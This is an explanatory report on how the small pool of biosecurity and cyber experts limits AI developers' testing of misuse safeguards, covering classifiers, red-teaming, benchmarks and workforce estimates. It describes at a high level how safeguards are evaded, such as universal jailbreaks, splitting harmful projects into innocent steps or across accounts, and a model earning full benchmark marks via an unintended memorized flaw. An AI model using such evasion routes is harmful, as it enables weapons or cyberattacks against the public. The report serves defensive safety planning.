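# The shortage of biosecurity and cyber experts as a limit on preparing AI misuse safeguards

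## What misuse safeguards are and who prepares them

A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using an AI model to cause serious harm. AI developers plan for harms that include biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. A model with enough knowledge of virology to help a vaccine researcher may also be able to help someone build a weapon, and a model that can find security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. So before releasing such a model, its developer builds safeguards, tests them and decides whether they are good enough. Safeguard readiness is the point at which the developer can conclude that the safeguards are good enough for that particular release.

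Much of this work is ordinary machine-learning engineering, but some of it needs domain experts, people who specialize in biological weapons risk or offensive cyber work (breaking into computer systems). There are few such people, and several developers and governments want them at the same time. Some of the work also requires a security clearance, which is a government's permission for an individual to see classified information.

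### Four layers

Developers use several safeguards together because they expect each one to let some misuse through. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, lists the options and their known weaknesses in a brief on biological misuse.

The first safeguard is refusal training, which is built into the model. The developer collects examples of good behavior, including polite refusals of requests for weapon instructions, and trains the model to imitate them. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and their preferences become a reward signal for further training. Some developers add prompts written to get past the model's refusals, so that it learns to resist them. This training changes the model's behavior but leaves its knowledge mostly intact. A prompt that gets around the refusals, known as a jailbreak, can still bring that knowledge out, and anyone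 able to retrain the model can undo the refusals. Removing hazardous material from the training data would target the knowledge itself, but the Forum points out that much of the same material supports vaccine work, and that a model can sometimes piece together a dangerous ability from harmless sources.

The next layer of safeguards consists of classifiers that work outside the model. A classifier is an AI system that labels conversations as harmful or harmless so that the developer can block or review the harmful ones. It can read what the user sends, what the model writes back, or both. A developer can prompt a general language model to act as a classifier, or train a dedicated one from written rules about what to allow, as Anthropic does with its Constitutional Classifiers. A dedicated classifier estimates the probability that a text is harmful, and the developer chooses the probability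 at which to block it. If this threshold is too low, the classifier blocks biologists' requests for help with ordinary biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists an update to the biology safeguards of an earlier model, Fable 5, that substantially reduced such false alarms. Classifiers also miss some misuse, particularly when a user breaks a harmful project into innocent-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts.

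Domain experts first become hard to replace when someone has to decide which biology counts as harmful. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents 542 test questions that mark the boundary. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote all of them by hand, and each question had to pass three rounds of expert review and reach consensus. The questions fall into three grades: 249 that a model should refuse to general users and answer only for specially vetted biosecurity researchers, 149 that it should answer for verified scientists, and 144 that it should answer for anyone. The last group includes harmless questions about alarming subjects, to catch models that refuse simply because a question mentions a pathogen.

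The line between legitimate and harmful requests is even harder to draw in cybersecurity. A company testing its own network and a criminal attacking it may type the same request, and even an expert cannot tell them apart from the text alone. Because many cyber abilities help both attackers and defenders, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) asks firms to weigh the benefits to defenders when they set their limits.

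The third layer, account monitoring and enforcement, looks at a user's activity over days or weeks instead of single messages. The developer looks for users who repeatedly probe a forbidden subject or try to get around the filters, even if no single message would trigger a classifier, and can then suspend their accounts. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it is hard to define abuse without invading privacy or flagging legitimate research.

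The last safeguard is restricted access, in which the developer decides who may use the model or its riskiest abilities. The developer may check identities, or start with a small group of known users and widen it later. Anthropic gives direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organizations. OpenAI initially blocked exploit creation (writing code that takes advantage of a security flaw) in GPT-6 Astra for everyone, and planned to open more advanced work to trusted users through a program called Daybreak, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Google gave cyber defenders access to Gemini 4 Carbon first, according to Constantin (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*.

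Unlike the other layers, restricted access lets a developer release a model to a few vetted users before its classifiers are finished. A late safeguard can therefore narrow a release instead of delaying it, so anyone counting delays has to specify whether they mean the restricted release or the general one.

The four layers are close to standard. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers them in the same order, from training to trusted access. There is much less agreement on how good the combination must be. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend a particular combination because measuring how well these techniques hold up against new attacks is still a research problem. Developers therefore have to judge whether their safeguards are ready, and they rely on experts to do so.

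### How developers test them

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as a real adversary would. For AI safeguards, this requires two skills that one person seldom has. A jailbreak specialist is good at getting past a model's safeguards but usually knows little virology, so a domain expert is needed to judge whether the model's output would actually help an attacker or is wrong but confidently stated.

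Red-teamers most want to rule out a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. Someone building a weapon has a long series of questions, so a universal jailbreak removes the safeguard for the whole project, while a method that works on one question and fails on the next is of limited use.

In its Gemini 4 Argon report, Google DeepMind separates coverage evaluations from adversarial robustness evaluations, and runs both for cyber and for weapons. Coverage is roughly whether the safeguards address the right material, and robustness is whether they hold when someone tries to bypass them. The split is useful for planning staff because coverage depends heavily on domain experts, while jailbreak specialists can do a good part of the robustness work, with a domain expert called in to grade what they extract.

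### Capability thresholds and the deadline they set

A developer doesn't need every layer at full strength for every model. It commits in advance to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it will require stronger safeguards, and publishes them in a safety framework. The names differ between companies.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to the Mythos 5.1 system card (the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards), a model with CB-1 abilities could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it by "functionally replacing rare expert talent", which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing them. To judge whether a model can replace rare experts, Anthropic needs some of those experts to compare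 it with.

OpenAI grades models as High or Critical. In cyber, it counts a model as Critical if the model can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further measures. Its current framework, version 3.1, dates from April 17, 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the document. The misuse part of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers cyber, harmful manipulation and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). Experts are involved from the start. To decide which CBRN scenarios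 deserved attention for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used expert surveys, its own specialists' judgment and published literature, and it called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain.

These thresholds have no dates attached, so the release plan sets the deadline for the safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level, before any external launch of a model that has reached a relevant level. If the safeguards are late, the developer either delays the launch or narrows it.

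The interval between assessing a model and releasing it can be short, because a developer can't assess a model until it exists. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber abilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before from test results and expert assessments. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, at most 33 days later. OpenAI had already rated earlier models High in cyber and had protections for them, but a month is still very little time to find, contract and brief people who have other jobs.

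### Where the leading models stand

Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1, the version before the current 5.2, has CB-1 abilities in biology and chemistry but falls short of CB-2. It had already called the same verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 was the most capable model it had evaluated in cyber, far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at exploit development and modestly ahead of Claude Mythos Preview.

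GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical in cyber (OpenAI, 2026). The company significantly strengthened its protections for that reason, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI rated an earlier model, GPT-5.5, High in biology and chemistry, according to a survey of classifications by Marshall and colleagues.

The same survey puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro below the Critical Capability Level for CBRN. Gemini 3 Pro reached the lower alert threshold, and Google took precautions for both models. These assessments are older than the ones for Anthropic and OpenAI. Google has since assessed Gemini 4 Argon in both CBRN and cyber, with independent outside testing in each. Google's decision to release Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first suggests worries similar to OpenAI's, but it is not a classification of the model.

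So at least two of the three companies have models past a threshold that calls for strong safeguards, and Anthropic is close enough to its next biology threshold that it is unsure whether it has crossed it. Safeguards for biology and cyber need to be prepared at the same time.

### Who wants the same people

Developers employ some domain experts and hire others through outside firms. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, lists the biological tests run on Claude Opus 4, including red-teaming by experts from the consultancy Deloitte, a virology test from the nonprofit SecureBio and questions from the research organization FutureHouse. Most of the *BioTIER* team is also at SecureBio, so the same small organization supplies tests of both models' knowledge and their refusals.

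Government institutes need such people too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models and their safeguards. CAISSI, the testing center at the US standards agency NIST, which took its current name in autumn 2026, does similar work. Other employers sought such experts before AI developers did. Public health agencies need people who understand dangerous pathogens, and defense and intelligence agencies need people who can break into systems. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) holds classified knowledge of nuclear weapons that developers cannot get by hiring on the open market.

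### The claim

These points suggest that, with the current number of experts, developers cannot prepare safeguards for several models or domains at once as fast as they could prepare each alone. This claim sounds nearly self-evident, but it must be more precise before evidence can count against it.

Suppose one model would reach safeguard readiness in $T_A$ weeks if nobody else were using the experts, and another would in $T_B$ weeks. If the claim is right, preparing both at once will make at least one of them take longer than it would alone, because experts it needed were busy with the other. If both finish on their solo schedules, the claim is wrong for that pair. If one finishes late because its classifier lacked computing power, that delay does not support the claim.

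A shortage of experts doesn't necessarily limit safeguard preparation, because the few experts may still have time available and safeguards can carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same protections as Opus 4.8, after judging that its chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5. It also released Fable 5.1 with biological safeguards it had already used on an earlier model. A model that reuses safeguards may need little additional expert work. Demand for experts should be greatest when a model crosses a new threshold, or when two companies working independently reach one in the same month.

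The claim about several domains is weaker than the claim about several models. Biology and cyber need different experts, so a biology project takes no time from a penetration tester. Work in one domain slows work in the other only if both need the same limited resource, such as jailbreak specialists, engineers who train classifiers, or time at a testing institute. Most of these aren't domain experts, so a company could have enough biologists and hackers and still be unable to prepare safeguards for both domains at once.

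## Listing the expert work and the hours it takes

Preparing safeguards requires domain experts for seven tasks, most of which need the output of an earlier one. Experts describe how an attack could happen, decide which requests the model should refuse, write or check examples for the classifiers, and write tests of what the model can do. Once the safeguards exist, red-teamers attack them, someone judges whether the extracted answers are dangerous, and the team repeats the affected tests after each fix. Much of the work on the first four tasks can start before the new model exists, but the last three need a nearly finished model, so they fall in the last weeks before release.

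### Modeling the threat

A threat model describes who might attack, what they would have to do and where an AI model could help them. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues built one for bacterial weapons in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (2025). They drafted an outline and asked ten biosecurity experts to correct it. The experts' current and former employers included the FBI's weapons of mass destruction directorate, the White House science office and the Johns Hopkins school of public health. The corrected version had 27 elements in nine categories. The ten experts then listed 117 tasks that would be necessary or useful to an attacker, and estimated how much a language model could help with each.

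Some threat modeling is microbiology, and some is about choosing targets or avoiding the police, so a terrorism researcher with no lab training can do part of it. The work doesn't depend on any earlier step, and the results should last. Ackerman and colleagues asked for tasks that would still apply in five years, so a developer could finish most of a threat model long before needing it. The safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) begins with threat modeling.

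Ten experts produced a threat model for bacteria only, and viruses and toxins would need their own. Ackerman and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody who builds such tests has planned or carried out a biological attack, so everyone reasons from past cases. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a later study of AI systems that do biology research, criticizes their framework for lacking an explicit escalation scale and for treating tasks separately instead of following misuse through a whole project.

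### Drawing the line and labeling examples

Once a developer has a threat model, it can decide what its AI model should refuse. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes the company's default for the general public, which is to offer high-level insight into sensitive biology but withhold step-by-step instructions and help with failed lab work. A policy writer can draft that rule, but applying it to a particular question takes someone who knows which steps would stop a novice and which ones any student could manage.

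Blocking a whole field takes less expert time and far less judgment than sorting the requests within it. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, redirecting requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that this means Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. It handles the newer version in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), both names refer to the same underlying model, and organizations can apply for Mythos through verification programs for the life sciences and cybersecurity. A developer short of biologists can therefore release on time with a broad block, but legitimate users lose the model's full capabilities in the blocked field.

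In cyber, it is hard to infer intent from the text of a request, so OpenAI relies more on the scale of the activity and on who is asking. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists large-scale automated vulnerability research and chained exploit development among the activities OpenAI blocks for users outside its trusted access program.

Once the line between allowed and disallowed requests is drawn, someone has to turn it into examples. In 2025, OpenAI hired people with master's degrees and PhDs in biology to help create and validate its evaluation data. For GPT-6 Astra's refusal training, it used real user traffic, synthetic conversations, and partly synthetic conversations based on threat scenarios. Engineers can produce such material in bulk with a language model, but experts matter for the scenarios that seed the examples and for the borderline cases. Biology and cyber specialists, along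 with OpenAI employees, validated the examples used to test GPT-6 Astra's misuse monitor.

Only some of this work carries over to the next model. OpenAI uses activation classifiers, which look for warning patterns in a model's internal activity. It has to retrain them for every model because the patterns differ. Retraining takes engineers and computing power, but OpenAI can reuse the labeled conversations if the policy hasn't changed.

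OpenAI also trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two don't fail on the same requests. A shortage of experts weakens this protection, because if the same three virologists define the dangerous cases for both, the cases they overlook will be missing from both.

### Writing tests of what a model can do

Capability tests, which show whether a model has reached a threshold, need questions that a search engine can't answer. Ackerman and colleagues recruited seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology, such as graduate students, to write theirs. They wanted the non-experts because an unskilled attacker asks different questions from a microbiologist. At least three people, including at least one expert, wrote questions for each of the 117 tasks. For tasks where the experts had predicted that AI could help extensively, the minimum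 was five people, including two experts.

The fifteen writers produced 2,991 questions, about 200 each. Researchers then removed questions that were easy to answer without AI, merged duplicates and set aside those about terrorism in general. They kept 1,361, or 46 percent, so anyone planning a similar exercise can expect to write about two questions for each one they keep. Later work turned the remaining questions into a set of 1,010 prompts.

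To build TroubleshootingBench, a test of practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI had scientists with PhDs write down 52 procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they changed several steps. They then wrote three questions for each procedure about a mistake and its result, and other experts reviewed the 156 questions. Twelve independent PhDs took the test to provide a human baseline, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4 percent, as an indicative threshold. In a group of twelve, that figure depends on the scores of a few people at the top. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4 percent, and OpenAI is considering retiring the test because models' scores may soon have no room to rise.

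The number of questions is a poor guide to the hours of expert work. The fourteen experts behind *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) wrote 107 tests, fewer than eight each, because most included data files for an AI agent to analyze. In the 46 dangerous scenarios, they hid the hazard in the data so that a quick look at the request would not reveal it. For each of the 61 routine scenarios, they cited a published study in which the task would have been relevant. They then reviewed one another's work.

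Two computational biologists led the initial design of the scenarios in *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents will design hazardous biological changes. They used language models as assistants and took their eight risk categories from treaties, laws and health guidelines instead of consulting a panel. These methods make a small team possible, but two people will catch fewer of each other's mistakes than the fifteen specialists who put every *BioTIER* question through three rounds of review.

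Models now score so well on expert-written questions that developers have started to look for unpublished facts to test them on. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's newest test of this kind, Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 private experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. Only the people who ran the experiments can supply such results, and each result stops being useful as a test once they publish it.

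Someone also has to decide what score on such tests should count as worrying. OpenAI found this difficult for three new tests it used on GPT-6 Astra, and surveyed 14 outside experts. The model scored well below the threshold on all three (on one, 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60), so somewhat different expert opinions would not have changed the conclusion, though they might for a model that scores 0.58.

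### Why red-teamers work in pairs

Red-teaming can start only when the policy is settled and the safeguards are running. In June 2025 OpenAI said that most expert red-teamers can't judge biological harm and most biologists have no experience in breaking models, so it is hard to find one person who can do both. Working alone, a jailbreak specialist may report a serious failure when the extracted instructions would never work, and a virologist will probably hit a refusal and conclude that the safeguards are fine.

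OpenAI used both groups. They worked separately on different parts of the testing, from risk coverage to robustness, and in pairs on the most sophisticated attacks. Pairing uses up expert-hours because the virologist sits idle while the jailbreak specialist tries different attacks. Sending the virologist a week's answers in one batch saves those hours, but the specialist may spend the week refining a method that produces nonsense.

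OpenAI soon had to apply these methods. It treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and run code, as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, and then did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI applies the corresponding safeguards to models it treats as High, so uncertainty about a model's abilities also adds to the demand for experts.

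Testers also benefit from experience with a particular developer. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI hired four private red-teaming organizations that it already knew. It says testers learn its policies and refine their methods by working with it across several launches. It gave them a special interface that showed which safeguard layer had blocked an attempt. A new contractor with equally good biologists would need time to learn the policies and develop its methods.

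### Checking cyber results by running them

Cyber teams can judge a jailbreak's output more easily than biologists can, because they can often run it. They can see whether exploit code takes over a test machine, but a biologist can't check instructions for a weapon by making the weapon.

OpenAI retested previously reported cyber jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra using ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The benchmark's software checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. None of the jailbreaks led to a qualifying exploit, and no expert had to read the transcripts to establish that.

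The same method helps to rate new jailbreaks. Some get past the refusals but leave the model less coherent and much less capable, which makes them less dangerous. OpenAI first measures how many forbidden requests a jailbreak gets the model to answer. It then tests the jailbroken model on a small part of ExploitBench, and afterward on the full benchmark, to measure how much ability remains. Anthropic reports similar evidence for Claude Fable 5. The model's cyber classifiers pass requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and, as expected, Fable 5 performs about as well on cyber tests as that older model.

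Automatic checks also show whether a safeguard still lets defenders work. Under the standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved creating a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, a trusted-access setting for defenders. In a similar biology test, an expert would have had to read many of the answers.

But a working exploit doesn't prove that the model exploited the intended flaw. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but took control using a different one memorized from its training data. The grading software gave it full marks. OpenAI warned that memorization may have inflated the results and built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. It also found that the public grader for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, could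 not reliably determine whether the model had found the intended flaw, so it had an AI agent audit the model's work.

Cyber experts are still needed, but they spend less of their time reading answers. They build and update the test environments, and they test models against targets that no benchmark covers. OpenAI's staff tested GPT-6 Astra against hardened browsers and operating systems, and the security firm Irregular did further testing.

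### Judging answers and retesting after a fix

In biology, people usually have to read AI models' answers to grade them. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, ran the prompts on an open model and asked 15 experts to judge 942 of its answers. Some had PhD-level training in microbiology or a related science, while others knew biodefense or the covert operations of terrorists and states. They rated each answer for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and the likelihood that a user would accept it. Multiple-choice questions would have allowed automatic grading, but the team wanted long, open answers like those a real attacker would seek.

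Each expert received between about 200 and 400 answers. That makes 3,000 to 6,000 readings in total, or three to six for every answer. If one reading with its five ratings takes five minutes, the exercise used 250 to 500 expert-hours. A planner can estimate the hours for a similar job as

$$H = \frac{A \times r \times m}{60}(1 + kf)$$

where $A$ is the number of answers, $r$ the number of experts who read each one, $m$ the minutes per reading, $k$ the number of retests and $f$ the share of answers that each retest covers. With 942 answers, three readers and five minutes, the first round takes about 236 hours. Each retest of a fifth of the answers adds 47. The minutes are the weakest part of the estimate, since an answer about an unfamiliar technique may send even a specialist to the library.

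Poor tools waste some of this time. Three of the 15 experts tried a new rating program that sometimes skipped answers, and all three switched to the old one, which the others found awkward to navigate.

A scoring rubric lets experts make some of their judgments before grading begins. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan tested whether a model would give operational help with biological weapons. Each attempt could earn up to 18 points across five or six criteria, and a score of at least 13 counted as a success for the attacker. An expert has to write the criteria, but a less specialized grader or another AI model may be able to apply them.

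Retesting needs the same skills as the first test, often at short notice. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives unusually exact dates for one example. SecureBio received access to the model on October 26, 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1 percent of requests in a test about evading DNA-order screening, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6. The replacement refused every request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release.

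The production classifiers had blocked all of these requests from the start, so ordinary users would not have received the help. The weakness still mattered because a jailbreak could defeat the classifiers, and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted users. SecureBio's virologists questioned the model by hand, alongside automated tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio's experts had to be available in the first week and again in the third. If they had taken another job on October 31, the corrected versions might have been released with less scrutiny.

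### Uplift studies take longer than a release cycle

An uplift study compares people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. The organizers often assign participants to the two groups at random, so that a difference in performance is more likely to come from the model than from differences between the participants. They have to recruit the participants, give them time to do the task, grade the results and analyze them. More domain experts can shorten the design and grading, but not the time that novices need to learn or that cells need to grow.

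The participants' own work is therefore likely to determine how long a laboratory trial takes. SecureBio completed its whole assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra in 18 days, which is too short for a trial that gives beginners several weeks in the lab. In June 2025, OpenAI described laboratory studies of novices, using harmless proxy tasks, as further research, and went ahead with its safeguards without waiting for the results. Such a study is more useful for setting thresholds for later models than for deciding whether to release the one it tested.

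Trials on paper are quicker to arrange because they need no laboratory. Anthropic ran a controlled trial of AI help with acquiring and planning for biological weapons when it released Claude 4. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) call such tests valuable but warn that outsiders can't put much weight on one whose methods they can't examine.

### What developers publish about effort

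The published figures count different things, and few of them are hours.

| Work | People | Amount of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial threat model, Ackerman and colleagues | 10 biosecurity experts | 27 elements, 117 tasks | Basis for the test questions |
| Questions for that model | 7 experts, 8 non-experts | 2,991 questions | 1,361 kept |
| Grading one model's answers, Ackerman and colleagues | 15 experts in microbiology, biodefense or covert operations | 942 answers, about 200–400 per expert | Five ratings for each answer |
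| TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI | PhD biologists as authors, 12 PhDs as baseline | 52 protocols, 156 questions | Expert threshold of 36.4% |
| *BioSecBench-Refusal* | 14 subject experts | 107 tests | 61 routine, 46 dangerous |
| Outside jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 4 private organizations | No hours given | No qualifying jailbreak |
| Part of the automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | AI attackers | About 200,000 GPU-hours | New jailbreaks found and addressed |
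| Bug bounty for Claude Fable 5, Puresource News | Bounty participants | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio | SecureBio staff, including virologists | 18 days | One weakness found, fixed and retested |

The red-teaming rows are of little use for estimating the demand for domain experts. OpenAI estimates the computing time for part of its automated attacks and notes that the figure excludes the attacking models. For its outside testers, it gives the number of organizations but not the number of people or their hours. The thousand hours on Claude Fable 5 come from a news site's account of a bounty program, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, and jailbreak specialists with no training in biology could have done that work.

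McCaslin and colleagues found that developers also often leave out basic facts about their capability tests. They consulted 23 experts and drew up a list of what a report on a biological or chemical test should contain. If people graded the answers, the developer should describe who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If the developer compares the model with humans, it should explain how it recruited them, since a claim that a model scored "above human average" means little unless readers know who those humans were. The list also includes how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, which would help readers judge whether experts were rushed.

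Some secrecy is justified, because the details of a dangerous test could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving those details to an independent body that can vouch for them publicly. The same worry doesn't seem to apply to staffing, since an attacker would learn almost nothing from reading that six virologists spent 40 hours each on red-teaming.

Published counts need checking. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a total of 50 scenarios for Gray Swan's biological test, but its counts for each subject area add up to 150. An estimate of the grading work based on that report could be off by a factor of three.

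### Where the work goes wrong

Experts disagree about what is dangerous, and a single score can hide that disagreement. On Gray Swan's rubric, an answer counts as dangerous at 13 points but not at 12, though two reasonable graders could easily differ by a point. Having several experts grade each answer shows a developer how often they disagree, but it takes more expert-hours than using one grader.

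An answer can also earn full marks without being much use to an attacker. When SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra, a model received full credit on both criteria of its DNA-screening test for the first time. SecureBio's experts then read the answer and found possible problems with efficiency and reliability, so it is uncertain whether the plan would work in practice. A developer relying on the score alone would have recorded a more serious finding than the evidence supported.

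Graders can also make the opposite mistake and overlook risky help because it looks harmless. In some of the GPT-6.2 Astra tests, the model replaced the dangerous material in a request with something benign and kept helping. A hurried grader might have marked this as safe, but SecureBio judged that the advice could still transfer to a dangerous case.

Refusal rates have a similar weakness. On *BioTIER*, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Not all of the remaining 17 percent are dangerous. When SecureBio tested the earlier model, it noted that answers other than refusals vary a lot in risk, so someone with the right training has to read them to judge how serious the gap is.

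Stricter safeguards also tend to block more harmless work. GPT-6 Astra answered 95.3 percent of the benign *BioTIER* requests, down from 99 percent for its predecessor. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic's August 2026 update to those safeguards cut the number of blocks by about 85 percent.

False alarms take up expert time if people have to review them. Suppose users have a million harmless biology conversations with a model each week, and its classifier wrongly flags half a percent of them, or 5,000. A specialist who can clear 20 flags an hour would need 250 hours to review them, which is more than six full-time jobs. One person could do the work if there were 85 percent fewer flags. OpenAI sends flagged activity through automated review first and uses human reviewers only when needed. This keeps most false alarms away from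 specialists, but it also means that the automated review determines which cases specialists see.

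## Estimating how many people can do the work

There is no census of people who can test an AI model for biological or cyber misuse. A planner can still get a rough figure by starting with a larger group that someone has counted, then multiplying by the share that meets each further requirement:

$$N = N_0 \times f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_n$$

Here $N_0$ is the starting group and each $f$ is the share that passes one step. Most of these shares are guesses, so each needs a second number, $k$, the factor by which it could plausibly be wrong in either direction. If the guesses are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the errors will partly cancel. The whole estimate could then be wrong by a factor of about

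$$K = \exp\sqrt{(\ln k_1)^2 + (\ln k_2)^2 + \cdots + (\ln k_n)^2}$$

When four guesses that could each be off by a factor of two are multiplied together, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 4 if their errors are independent, or 16 if all four are wrong in the same direction.

### Biologists who know dangerous pathogens

The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. Anyone who handles them must first pass a security risk assessment, a kind of background check. The program had 8,902 active assessments in 2024, across 230 universities, companies, government laboratories and other organizations.

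That figure is a good starting point because it is an actual count, but it includes technicians and animal-care staff as well as senior scientists. It also includes people who work on threats to farming. African swine fever virus, which doesn't infect humans, is one of the program's most commonly registered agricultural agents.

About 52 percent of the organizations work with Tier 1 agents, which carry the greatest risk of misuse. If these organizations are of average size, they have about 4,600 of the approved people. If 30 percent of those people are scientists experienced enough to tell a workable plan from one that only sounds workable, that leaves about 1,400. Each of them knows some organisms much better than others.

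Many of these people won't be available to an AI developer. A university scientist may need an employer's permission for outside work, and some people don't want to think about weapons in their free time. If 35 percent are willing and allowed to help, about 490 remain.

### Why weapons experience is rarer than virology

Universities teach virology, journals publish it, and students can learn the methods from supervisors who use them every day. There is no comparable way to train new people in the practical knowledge of biological weapons programs. The United States ended its offensive program in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans such programs. Someone who joined the American program at 25 in its final year would now be 82. The Soviet Union kept a secret program going until about 1992, so even its youngest scientists are now close to 60.

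Medical research doesn't replace this experience. A vaccine researcher needs to understand how a virus causes disease, but has no reason to learn how a weapons program organized production or why its projects failed. Those failures matter for judging an AI model's advice, because a plan can seem sound and still fail for reasons that appear only in practice. Governments keep much of this knowledge secret, and work that draws on the secret material requires a security clearance, which further limits who can do it.

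Few AI safeguards require experience in a weapons program. People also learn to think like an attacker through threat assessment, biodefense research, police work on biological crime and earlier red-teaming. If one in ten of the 490 experienced pathogen scientists has such a background, about 49 people remain.

The starting count also omits many suitable people. It excludes nearly everyone outside the United States, as well as retired scientists and biosecurity specialists who no longer work in a laboratory. Some of the specialists who wrote *BioTIER*'s questions may never have needed approval to handle a select agent. Multiplying by three allows for such people, though the true multiplier could easily be 1.5 or 6.

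| Step | Share or multiplier | People left | Could be wrong by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved to handle select agents, 2024 | – | 8,902 | – | Federal Select Agent Program |
| At an organization with Tier 1 agents | 52% | 4,600 | Small | Share of organizations, assuming equal size |
| Experienced scientist | 30% | 1,400 | 2 | Assumption |
| Willing and allowed to help | 35% | 490 | 1.75 | Assumption |
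| Adversarial experience | 10% | 49 | 2.5 | Assumption |
| Add people outside the program | × 3 | 150 | 2 | Assumption |

The combined error is a factor of about 4.3, which gives a range of roughly 35 to 600 people. The bottom of that range is probably too low, because *BioTIER*, *BioSecBench-Refusal* and the threat-modeling and grading panels of Ackerman and colleagues had places for 54 experts in total. Some people may have served on more than one panel, and some probably lacked adversarial experience, but 50 is still a more believable minimum than 35.

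Most of these people have other jobs, so their number matters less than the hours they can spare. If 150 people each have five hours a week, they can supply about 750 expert-hours a week to all developers and governments together. Over a 33-day period like the one before GPT-6 Astra's release, that comes to about 3,500 hours. The grading exercise of Ackerman and colleagues probably took 250 to 500 hours, so 150 people could complete between seven and fourteen exercises of that size in the period, and 50 people could complete between two and five.

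The five-hour figure is a guess. A developer can get eight times as many hours from a person by hiring them full-time, but the other developers then lose the five hours they might have used.

### What employers ask for and what they pay

Job advertisements give some evidence of whom developers consider qualified. In a 2026 advertisement for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, OpenAI describes a suitable candidate as having at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also wants an adversarial mindset, good judgment about sensitive information and strong operations or program management experience. The job pays $158,400 to $320,000 a year plus equity.

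Few people will meet all of the job's requirements. The person hired will shape the biology tests, check red-teamers' reports and run the company's biology bounty program, including the final risk review before OpenAI pays an award. They will also invite "known experts" to join the bounty program, so OpenAI expects to find at least some of its outside researchers through people it already knows.

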